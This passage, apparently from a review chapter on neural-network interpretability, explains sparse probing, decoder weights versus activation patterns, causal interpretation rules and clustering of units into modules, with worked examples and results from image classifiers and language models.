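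The removal test measures this kind of repetition, which is different from a distributed code. In the network with a hundred copies of a dog unit, if LASSO picks a few copies per round, accuracy will stay high for many rounds even though the code is entirely local. In the rotated dot network, a decoder for *a* needs both hidden units, so removing them leaves no units to decode from, and accuracy collapses after one round even though the code is distributed. A slow decline shows that many separate groups of units each carry enough information to predict the label.

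Large networks normally have some redundancy of this kind, which *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) calls *diffused redundancy*. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, a decoder fitted to a random 20 per cent of the units in the next-to-last layer classified CIFAR-10 images with an accuracy within 5 per cent of that of a decoder fitted to the whole layer. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found similar redundancy in language models, where randomly chosen neurons predicted some complex properties of syntax well. A removal test therefore needs a control in which the analyst deletes the same number of randomly chosen units. If accuracy falls no faster when the analyst deletes the units selected using the decoder, those units matter no more than random ones.

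Some researchers remove directions instead of units. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) fitted a decoder to a video model's activations, projected out the decoder's weight direction, and repeated both steps until accuracy reached chance. This took about 40 to 50 rounds for an object's direction of motion at the depth where it first became reliably decodable, and up to 80 near the output. It took about 20 rounds for whether a scene was physically possible. The researchers concluded that the model represents these properties in many dimensions.

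*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a count need not measure how many dimensions a network uses for something. The dot network can illustrate the argument. In the unrotated version, removing the direction that predicts a leaves only b, so the count is 1. If the hidden units are instead h1 = a + b and h2 = b, a perfect decoder for a is h1 − h2, with weights in the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular combination, h1 + h2, which equals a + 2b. This still has a correlation of 0.45 with a when a and b are independent and equally variable, so a second decoder does better than chance and the count rises to 2. The counts differ even though both networks contain the same information and a single quantity determines the label in each.

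Jin and colleagues point out that this doesn't undermine other evidence from such experiments. In the video study, changing the activations along one decoder direction left errors of more than 80 degrees from the intended direction of motion, while changing them along all the decoder directions reduced the error to less than half a degree. Many directions therefore affect what a decoder recovers. But the experiment measured the decoded direction of motion, so it doesn't show that the video model itself relies on all of them.

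### Sparse probing in language models

Researchers who study language models call the same idea sparse probing. They limit a decoder to k units and measure how its accuracy changes with k. If a decoder that reads one unit is as accurate as one that reads 256, a single unit is enough to recover the information. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread more widely.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied this to more than 100 properties of text in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted a decoder to 256 units, kept the units with the largest weights, refitted, and repeated this until one unit remained. In early layers, decoding word pairs such as "social security" depended on combinations of units. Three units each responded to that phrase and to many unrelated ones, but the sum of their activations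 separated it almost perfectly from everything else tested. In the middle layers, single units seemed dedicated to broad properties, such as whether a text was in French. Setting one French unit to zero raised prediction error on French by 8 per cent on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest.

A probe can improve from k = 1 to k = 3 for several reasons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", for which a network might have one unit for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. No single unit would predict the combination well, but the three together would, even though each has a clear meaning of its own. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that sparse probes can overlook redundant units, and recommend repeatedly removing units to find them all.

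*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined a group of six units behind a model's handling of "an" before a vowel, after ablating nearly all the other units of the same type in their layers. It scored the change in the model's predictions, with 0 meaning no change. The score was 0.06 with all six units present, 4.56 with none, and 0.68 with only the most important one. A search for the sparsest explanation could reasonably stop at that one unit, but it would then miss several others that could partly make up for its loss.

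Sparse probing has since become a standard benchmark. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores the best one or five elements of a model's representation on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The elements may be either units or features (directions that an auxiliary model has learned from the activations). In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared units with the features of transcoders, which are auxiliary models that imitate a layer while using only a few features at a time. After the researchers set all but the most active units to zero for each input, the units did as well or better on these tasks in all eight comparisons.

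Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the benchmark can mislead. On 1,500 word pairs, the selected units had an average AUC of 0.988. The AUC is the chance that a unit is more active for a random positive example than for a random negative one. But the text that activated each selected unit most almost never contained the target pair, compared with 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features. Both results can hold because word pairs are rare. If a pair occurs once in 100,000 words and the negative examples are typical text, a unit with an AUC of 0.988 is still more active for about 1,200 other words than for the pair.

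The results also vary between models. According to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), decoders for numbers in the middle layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model needed very few weights, while those for the larger OLMo 7B and Phi 15B had weights that were spread more widely. The decoders' sparsity was unrelated to the models' performance at arithmetic.

### Information that is present but not used

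High accuracy on held-out inputs shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the label. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be present but not linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction and describes a nonlinear decoder that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. A decoder may also detect a broader category than the one intended. Gurnee and colleagues note that a decoder trained to separate politicians from random words may only detect people, since few random words refer to people who are not politicians.

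High decoding accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information, as Huang and Chang's counting network showed. It may not even help locate the function. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) fitted decoders to all 4,096 activations at each layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. The decoders reached ceiling accuracy at every layer, but intervening on the activations had its largest effect at layer 5. A decoder limited to one direction was more informative, but it was accurate over a range of 16 layers and could not single out layer 5.

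A network may also use something other than what the decoder relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a decoder for truth in a language model told to answer "true" or "false" incorrectly. The researchers described the activations in terms of 16,384 learned features and made two rankings, one by how closely each feature matched the decoder's weights and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing shared features changed up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked highly only for the decoder and 1 per cent for random ones. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with figures of 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent respectively. Some gap is expected because the shared features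 were chosen partly for sensitivity. Even so, most of the features that best matched an accurate decoder were not the ones to which the answer was most sensitive.

Decoding can still supply candidates for an intervention, including some that a search for selective units would miss. In *Neural representations of faces are widely distributed and highly individualized*, Colón and Rogers (2026) used iterated LASSO on 17 people to locate voxels in each person's brain that distinguished faces from places and objects, including some far from the standard face areas. They then stimulated those locations magnetically during a task with faces. The effects on behaviour resembled those of stimulating the standard face areas.

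## What do a decoder's weights say about the units that receive them?

The units to which a decoder gives the largest weights may not be the ones that carry the information, even when the decoder is the best one possible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and the argument applies equally to the activations of hidden units.

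### Weights that cancel noise

Their simplest example translates into two units with activations

x1 = s + d and x2 = d

where s is the signal of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat in a brain recording. If s is 1 and d is 5, the activations are 6 and 5. The first unit alone is a poor guide to s because d swamps it, but x1 − x2 equals s exactly. The best decoder therefore has weights of 1 and −1, and the second unit gets as much weight as the first although it contains no signal. Statisticians call such a unit a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from one brain region and also relies on a noise measurement from an unaffected one.

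A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example, two classes have average activations of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the activations follow a bell curve with the covariance matrix

Σ = (1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15)

so x1 has a variance of 1.02, x2 has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The second unit behaves identically in both classes, so on its own it gives no information about the class. For data like these, the optimal decoder is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class averages, here (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

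w = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3)/0.063 = (7.14, 14.29)

or (1, 2) after rescaling. Within a class, x1 falls by 0.30/0.15 = 2 on average when x2 rises by 1, so adding 2 × x2 removes that part of the noise. A guess based on x1 alone would be right about 93 per cent of the time, while one based on x1 + 2 × x2 would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

This weight is large partly because x2 varies much less than x1. If the analyst first divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation, the weight of x2 would be 0.43 times that of x1 instead of twice as large. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that researchers must divide weights fitted to standardised activations by each unit's standard deviation before using them in an ablation. Otherwise the ablation removes a different direction from the one the decoder used.

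A unit can also have a negative weight even though its activity increases with the decoded signal. If x1 = 2s + d and x2 = s + d, a decoder can recover s by computing x1 − x2, which gives the second unit a negative weight although it is more active when s is high.

### Converting weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A backward model computes the variable of interest from the activations, as a decoder does:

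ŝ = wᵀx

where wᵀx is the weighted sum of the activations and ŝ is the decoder's estimate. A forward model goes the other way and describes the activations as the variable's contribution plus noise:

x = aŝ + ε

The vector a is called the activation pattern. Each entry is how much one unit's activation changes, on average, when ŝ rises by 1.

The pattern can be derived from the weights in a few steps. Subtract each unit's average so that all the activations have a mean of zero, and require the noise ε to be uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides of the forward model with ŝ gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a × Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is wᵀx, the left side equals Σx w, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the activations over all inputs. Dividing by the variance gives a = Σx w/Var(ŝ). For a decoder that estimates several variables at once, the weights and patterns become the columns of matrices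 W and A, and the formula becomes

A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

where Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the estimates.

In the two-class example, Σx includes the difference between the classes, so the variance of x1 is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. With w = (1, 2), Σx w is (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). Dividing by the variance of ŝ, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first unit differs between the classes.

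The conversion assumes that both models are linear, that no estimated variable is a weighted sum of the others, and that the noise is uncorrelated with the estimates. Under these conditions, each decoder corresponds to exactly one pattern. But the pattern describes ŝ, which may differ from the variable the analyst intended to decode. If the decoder fails to remove all of d, units that carry only d will appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

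They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The decoders gave large weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the LASSO penalty and 0.76 with the ridge penalty. Conversion raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. Penalties helped but did not solve the problem, because a few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels.

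For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern produced by this conversion is proportional to the covariance between each unit's activation and the label. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the unit's average activations in the two classes. An analyst could therefore get the same pattern by examining the units one at a time. Combining units improves the prediction of the label, but not the map of which units reflect it.

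Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared weights and patterns in the hidden layers of image classifiers. They planted artificial features in the training images, such as a timestamp on 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. They measured the direction in which each feature moved the activations by comparing images with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for all three datasets with planted features, the pattern was closer to this direction than the decoder's weights were, although the weights were better at separating images with the feature from those without it. The units with the largest pattern entries for the timestamp responded to it, but some of the units with the largest weights responded to other things.

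There is no general formula for nonlinear models, so Gjølbye and colleagues use a local approximation: they fit a linear model around each input and convert its weights into a pattern. In their example, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), so several standard explanation methods assign high importance to x3. The local approximation reduces the importance of x3 to almost zero.

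*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines a different remedy, transforming the data first so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Weights and patterns then point in the same direction. For hidden units, however, each transformed feature is generally a mixture of several units, so its weight no longer corresponds to a single unit.

### A unit can reflect a signal without being used

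Suppose h3, the copy of h1 added to the unrotated dot network, had no connection to the outputs. It would still have the same entry as h1 in the pattern for a, but setting it to zero would not change the outputs.

An analyst who relies on the pattern can make the opposite error and dismiss a unit that the network needs. Suppose a network's output is x1 − x2, with x1 = s + d and x2 = d as before. The pattern for s has a zero entry for x2, but setting x2 to zero changes the output from s to s + d. The decoder's weights would be the better guide here, because the network cancels the noise in the same way as the decoder.

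Haufe and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a surgeon who must decide where to cut without damaging a function. Patterns alone can't answer that question, because a region with no signal may still supply the correction that other regions depend on.

### Which results support conclusions about cause?

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions two tests justify. An encoding test checks whether a unit's activation varies with the experimental condition. A decoding test checks whether removing the unit, while keeping all the others, would make the best possible decoder less accurate. The conclusions also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the activity and can be assigned at random, or a response, which comes after the activity and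 can't be assigned by the experimenter.

| Varies with the condition? | Improves decoding? | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

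"Context" means that the unit helps the decoder discount irrelevant variation in other units, as a suppressor does. Even with a nonlinear decoder, a decoding test alone supports no conclusion about a particular unit, whether the decoded variable is a stimulus or a response. An encoding test alone can identify the units that a stimulus affects, but it can only rule out units as causes of a response.

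Suppose a stimulus and unit 2 both drive unit 1. Unit 2 improves decoding because the decoder can subtract unit 2's influence on unit 1, even though the stimulus does not affect unit 2. If instead the stimulus drives unit 1 and unit 1 drives unit 2, the stimulus does affect unit 2, but unit 2 adds nothing to the decoder once unit 1 is known.

Suppose unit 1 drives both unit 2 and the response. Unit 2 then varies with the response without causing it. If instead unit 2 drives unit 1, and unit 1 drives the response, then unit 2 is a cause, but a decoder that includes unit 1 does not need it. Even a unit that varies with the response and that the decoder needs may not be a cause, because an unmeasured factor may drive both the unit and the response.

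Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 people whom they told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They divided the recordings into six components and measured the strength of one rhythm in each. The rhythm's strength varied with the instruction in all six, but only two components, from areas involved in movement and vision, improved decoding. They concluded that the instruction affected at least one of these two directly and the other four only indirectly.

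In an artificial network, decoding a property of the input corresponds to the stimulus setting if the analyst varies that property independently of everything else. Sentences from a corpus usually don't meet this condition. For example, if the past-tense sentences come mostly from novels, a unit that responds to fiction will seem to respond to tense. Decoding a property of the model's answer corresponds to the response setting, where even a unit that passes both tests is only a possible cause.

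The rules also assume that statistical independence reflects the causal structure and isn't a coincidence. Weichwald and colleagues argue that exceptions are unlikely in nature, but redundant units in a trained network can produce them. If h1 and h3 both receive a directly and are exact copies, neither improves decoding when the other is present. The rules would then classify both as indirect effects, although both are direct.

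### How common are misleading weights?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) replied in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were special cases with weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity from 38 usable electrodes inside one patient's brain. They assigned short stretches of the recording to two imaginary conditions, A and B, and added an artificial signal to condition A. Across simulations, they varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that carried it, from 2 to all 38.

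Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda then fitted two kinds of decoder and ranked the channels by weight. False positives, channels that ranked highly without carrying the signal, occurred only when the signal was weak, and even then were rarely among the ten highest-ranked channels. Testing one channel at a time also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. They concluded that weights can sometimes be trusted as a guide to the signal, though it is hard to know when.

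The simulations show that misleading weights aren't inevitable, but not that such weights are rare. The researchers note that they did not vary the correlations between channels, which make it useful for a decoder to give weight to a channel without signal. Also, when most channels carry the signal, few are left that could be false positives.

A strong signal does not always help either. In the example with two classes, moving the averages from ±1.5 to ±15 multiplies both weights by ten but leaves their ratio at 1 to 2. One decoder in the simulations was a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between the classes. Its weights move closer to the direction of the signal as the noise becomes small compared with the gap, so whether a strong signal helps depends partly on the decoder.

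Measurements in language models suggest that a decoder's weights and pattern often differ greatly in hidden layers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 decoders using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The median cosine was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99.

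Correlated noise may not explain the whole gap, because units with small variance tend to receive large weights even when their noise is independent. In these models, ranking the units by weight would give a very different list from ranking them by pattern. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Each decoder was fitted five times on overlapping data, and the two least similar fits had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84 for the weights, depending on the model, and 0.99 for the patterns.

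### Ranking neurons in language models

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a method that ranks a language model's neurons by the absolute size of their weights in a linear decoder. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared this ranking with others, including one based on the difference between class averages. They used a multilingual model with 768 units per layer and studied grammatical properties such as tense and number.

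They first set the selected units to zero, but this revealed little, because they could remove about 400 units from layer 2 without changing the model's output. They then shifted the selected units towards their average for the other label and counted how often the predicted word changed only in that label, for example from present "makes" to past "made". For Spanish number in layer 12, the success rate levelled off at 40 per cent with 80 units chosen by the difference in averages, and at 23 per cent with 150 units chosen by weight. For English tense in the same layer, choosing by weight did slightly better (51 against 46 per cent) but took 60 units instead of 30.

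Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the ranking by averages tends to find more of the units that the model uses. However, their comparison favoured that ranking because they shifted each unit in proportion to its difference in averages, so units with large differences moved furthest.

Researchers still choose neurons by their weights. *H-Neurons* (2025) fitted LASSO decoders to distinguish true answers from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. In six language models, usually less than 0.1 per cent of neurons received non-zero weights. It called these hallucination-associated neurons and proposed them as targets for intervention. The decoder predicts a property of the answer, so this is the response setting, and the weights alone can't show that any of these neurons causes hallucinations.

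*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested the claim. The selected neurons predicted hallucinations well, and suppressing them as a group changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the study found no evidence that these neurons were the only ones involved. LASSO had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The group therefore affects the model's answers, but which neurons are in it depends partly on the fitting procedure and the data.

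*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemma-2-2B. Decoder weights on the raw activations clustered around zero with no outliers, so there was no obvious cutoff for choosing important units. Weights on features that an auxiliary model had learned from the activations included a few outliers, and the researchers selected those features for further training. The lack of outliers in the weights on raw activations doesn't prove that the code is distributed, since a ridge penalty would also spread the weights.

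Large weights sometimes identify units that matter. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) examined a network that helps estimate the effect of a medical treatment. A decoder predicted one of the patients' background characteristics from the hidden units. Ablating the units with the largest weights changed the estimated treatment effect considerably, while ablating random units or those with the smallest weights changed it much less.

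In other cases the decoder and the model rely on different features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which learned features in Llama-3.2-1B contributed to a decoder's score and which contributed to the model's answer. For each of four concepts, the researchers ablated the features that contributed only to the decoder's score (between about 11 and 244 features). Ablating them clearly changed the decoder's score for three of the concepts but flipped none of the model's answers.

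## Can units be grouped into modules by how they act together?

Clustering doesn't require labels, unlike a decoder, which can only find functions the analyst has labels for. The analyst measures how similarly each pair of units behaves and looks for groups whose members behave more like one another than like other units. Each group is a candidate module.

### Turning similarities into clusters

The most common measure of similarity between two units is the correlation between their activations over many inputs. Neuroscientists call this kind of statistical dependence functional connectivity, to distinguish it from physical connections. A layer of 64 units has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 pairs. Their similarities form a graph in which each point is a unit and each line's strength is the similarity of the two units it joins.

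An algorithm then divides the graph into clusters. One popular criterion is the modularity score, which Girvan and Newman developed for social and biological networks:

Q = sum over clusters of (w − d²)

For each cluster, w is the share of the graph's total similarity that lies between the cluster's members. A unit's total strength is the sum of the strengths of its lines, and d is the cluster's share of the total strength of all units. If the lines joined units at random, but each unit kept its total strength, a share of about d² would fall inside the cluster. Q is therefore positive when the clusters contain more similarity than expected by chance.

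Suppose units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, units 3 and 4 also have a similarity of 0.8, and the other four pairs have 0.1 each, for a total of 2.0. With the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each cluster has w = 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 and d = 0.5, so Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. With {1, 3} and {2, 4}, w is 0.05 for each cluster and Q is −0.4. Putting all four units in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. The division with the highest Q keeps the similar pairs together, and the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. Larger graphs have too many possible divisions to try them all, so programs search for one with a high Q.

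A high Q means that the similarities fall into blocks, but it doesn't establish that each block has its own function, which damage could remove without affecting the others.

### Similar responses or similar effects?

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, examined how much the modules depend on how similarity is defined. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy.

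Lange and colleagues used two "upstream" measures, which compare how units respond to inputs, and two "downstream" measures, which compare the units' effects. The upstream measures were the covariance of the units' activations across images and how similarly the units reacted to small changes in an image's pixels. The first downstream measure was whether small changes to two units would move the network's outputs in the same way, and the second was how much one unit's effect on the network's error depended on the other's activation. The researchers applied each measure with and without rescaling, which made eight versions, and searched for the clusters with the highest Q.

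Measures from the same family usually produced similar clusters, but different families showed little agreement. All comparisons were within a single layer of a single network, so the disagreement came entirely from the different definitions of similarity.

The unconnected copy of h1 in the dot network, h3, shows how this can happen. The two units are identical by the upstream measures but unrelated by the downstream ones. Units can also be nearly unrelated upstream but similar downstream. In a digit classifier, a unit that responds to loops and one that responds to straight tails might have almost uncorrelated activations across images, yet both could raise the output for "9". Lange and colleagues found the same gap between the two families of measures in 500 untrained networks, where it was slightly wider, so training had not created it.

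Lange and colleagues had expected dropout, which switches off random units during training, to spread functions over many units and so lower Q, but it raised Q more than either of the penalties on connection weights that they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but similarity within clusters increased because dropout made groups of units behave like near-copies of one another. In the four-unit example, raising the similarity within each pair from 0.4 to 0.8 increases Q from 0.17 to 0.30 with the same two clusters. They concluded that this increase has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. It also fits the earlier finding of Gale and colleagues that high rates of dropout increase the number of local codes.

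None of the four measures distinguishes the rotated dot network from the unrotated one. On a square page, h1 and h2 are uncorrelated in both. In the rotated version, a small change in h1 moves both outputs by 0.71 times as much, and a small change in h2 moves one output by 0.71 times as much and the other by −0.71 times as much. Multiplying the two effects on each output and adding the products gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as in the unrotated version. The other two measures are also zero if the error is the sum of the squared errors in a and b. An analyst would conclude that h1 and h2 belong to different modules, which is true only of the unrotated network.

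### Testing whether clusters are specialised

A year earlier, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared clusters with random groups of units. The clusters came from spectral clustering, a method for splitting units into groups with as little similarity between them as possible.

In the four-unit example, we can give the units the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, then replace each value with the sum of the other units' values, weighted by similarity. Units 1 and 2 each get 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6, while units 3 and 4 get −0.6. Every value has been multiplied by 0.6, so the original list is an eigenvector of the table of similarities. Its signs mark the two clusters. In a larger graph, the algorithm computes several eigenvectors, which gives each unit several values, and groups units whose values are close. Unlike a search for the highest Q,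 this method requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters. Hod and colleagues used 16 for small and medium-sized image classifiers and 32 for those trained on ImageNet.

They built graphs either from the absolute values of the connection weights between units, which requires no data, or from squared Spearman correlations between activations. They split each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

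They then silenced each cluster and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from silencing each of 19 random sets. By chance, a cluster should do more damage than all 19 only one time in 20. Unusually damaging clusters were more common than chance would predict, but the average cluster was not always more damaging than a random set. On an index where 1 means equal damage and 2 is the maximum, clusters based on weights across the whole network averaged 1.21 in one ImageNet classifier and 0.68 in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10. The damage from silencing clusters was also generally spread more evenly over the image classes than the damage from silencing random sets.

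Redundancy makes this test harder to interpret. Silencing a random set of units usually leaves similar units that can compensate, while silencing a cluster of near-copies removes them all at once. Silencing a cluster could therefore be unusually damaging because it removes every copy of a signal, even if that signal serves many functions.

Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite all the units of a cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can do this, the units probably respond to related features. In the CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on activations scored 1.33 and 1.38 on the same kind of index, depending on whether the clustering covered the whole network or one layer at a time. Part of this advantage is expected, because units that vary together across ordinary images should be easier to excite together. Clusters based on weights aren't chosen this way, and they scored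 0.87 and 1.01. But in the ImageNet networks, the weight-based clusters scored between 1.04 and 1.10, which is modest but independent evidence that clusters of connected units respond to related features.

Hod and colleagues recommend clustering as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does or how it relates to other groups.

### Why units can be correlated without sharing a function

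Two units may be correlated because one drives the other or because both receive the same signal. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) showed in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* that shared input alone can produce apparent modules. They fed random numbers into two input units and connected these to 100 other units with random weights. The network was not trained on any task, and the 100 units were not connected to each other. Their correlations still formed clear modules, whose boundaries depended on the signs of the incoming weights.

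If the two inputs are independent and equally variable, a unit with incoming weights of 1 and 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with a unit whose weights are 1 and 0.5, and 0 with one whose weights are −1 and 1. With more input units, the boundaries became less clear. Correlation alone can't distinguish such a network from one in which the units drive each other, so some researchers use regression to measure what one unit predicts about another once the remaining units are known.

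Correlations also depend on the inputs, as in the stretched page example for the rotated dot network. Tanner and colleagues found a similar effect in a network trained on two tasks. They could tell which task the network was performing just from how its units divided into modules. The modules an analyst finds therefore depend on the chosen inputs as well as the network.

Despite these problems, clusters can correspond to groups of units that the network uses to make decisions. Tanner and colleagues trained a recurrent network to decide which of two fluctuating signals had the higher average. Maximising Q on the correlations gave four modules. One became more active as evidence for signal 1 accumulated, and another as evidence for signal 2 accumulated. Cutting the first module's connections to the outputs reduced accuracy to nearly zero when signal 1 was the right answer and had no effect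 when signal 2 was. Cutting the second module's connections had the opposite effect.

This has the form of a double dissociation, but between two answers to one question. A network that had lost the information about the signals would be right about half the time by chance. Accuracy near zero suggests that the network consistently gave the other answer, because one side of the comparison no longer reached the outputs. The separation between the two modules also depends on how negative correlations are treated. Tanner and colleagues used a version of Q that tends to separate negatively correlated units. Lange and colleagues took absolute values, which make units with opposite responses count as similar, so their method might have merged the two modules.

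### Functional networks in language models

Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models, where the large number of units makes an automatic method attractive. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) jointly divides the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a set of input texts into modules. Each module consists of some neurons and the texts on which they are most active. The algorithm moves neurons and texts between modules to maximise the product of the average activation within modules and a score that favours modules of similar size.

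The method achieved higher values of this objective than k-means, spectral clustering and other standard algorithms, as expected, since it was designed to maximise that objective. It assigns every neuron to exactly one module, and the analyst chooses the number of modules, which was between 5 and 20 in the comparison. It would therefore return the requested number of modules for any network, including one with no separable functions.

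Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis from brain imaging. This method treats the recorded activations as mixtures of hidden source signals, much as microphones in a room record different mixtures of the same voices. It estimates sources that are as statistically independent as possible, and how strongly each neuron reflects each source. They called the neurons that most strongly reflected a source a functional network. These networks can share neurons, unlike the clusters above.

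Liu and colleagues extracted ten networks from 100 texts of each of four types (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code) and looked for matches in networks extracted from single texts. They counted two networks as similar if they shared more than 20 per cent of their combined neurons. Two networks of 30 neurons reach 20 per cent with only 10 neurons in common (10 out of 50). GPT-2, the smallest of the three models, had many matches. In ChatGLM3-6B, the largest, five of the ten networks had no matches and the others had at most 11. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few to capture them.

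They then set the neurons in these networks to zero. They counted 9,216 neurons in GPT-2, including only the outputs of one type of layer. After further training to sort news articles into four topics, the model was right 86.1 per cent of the time. Zeroing a network of 36 neurons reduced this to 57.5 per cent, while zeroing one of 72 neurons left it at 84.7 per cent. Zeroing a random 15 per cent of all the neurons, nearly 1,400, left it at 84.9 per cent. This shows that some of the networks contain neurons the model depends on.

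The results for larger models are more dramatic but less informative. When Liu and colleagues silenced all ten networks in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell to zero on five of the seven tests. Guessing would have scored far above zero on several of these tests, which offer only two possible answers, so the model had apparently stopped giving recognisable answers. In ChatGLM3-6B, silencing a single network could make the model repeat one number endlessly instead of summarising a news story. Damage this general doesn't show that a network serves a particular function. Showing that would require a double dissociation.

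Liu and colleagues also silenced every neuron outside the extracted networks. They report that keeping about 10 per cent of neurons was enough for acceptable performance. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses the same approach to make models smaller. Some of the scores may overstate how much ability the models kept. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B both scored 69.13 per cent with four different sets of neurons, which suggests that each model was giving a single answer to every sentence.

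### Hubs are not modules

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built a graph for each text by correlating the activations of every pair of units in a layer over the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). In three small models, a linear decoder given all the correlations explained about 85 per cent of the variation in how well the model predicted the text, compared with about 40 per cent for a decoder given activations. But the comparison was uneven because the first decoder had many more inputs. GPT-2's 768 activations per layer produce a table of 589,824 correlations.

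The graphs for different texts had much in common, including the same highly connected units, or hubs. Zheng and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of hubs to zero in one middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models (9 to 51 units per model). Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 45.4 to 69.8 per cent. Setting the same number of randomly chosen units to zero reduced it by less than 1 per cent.

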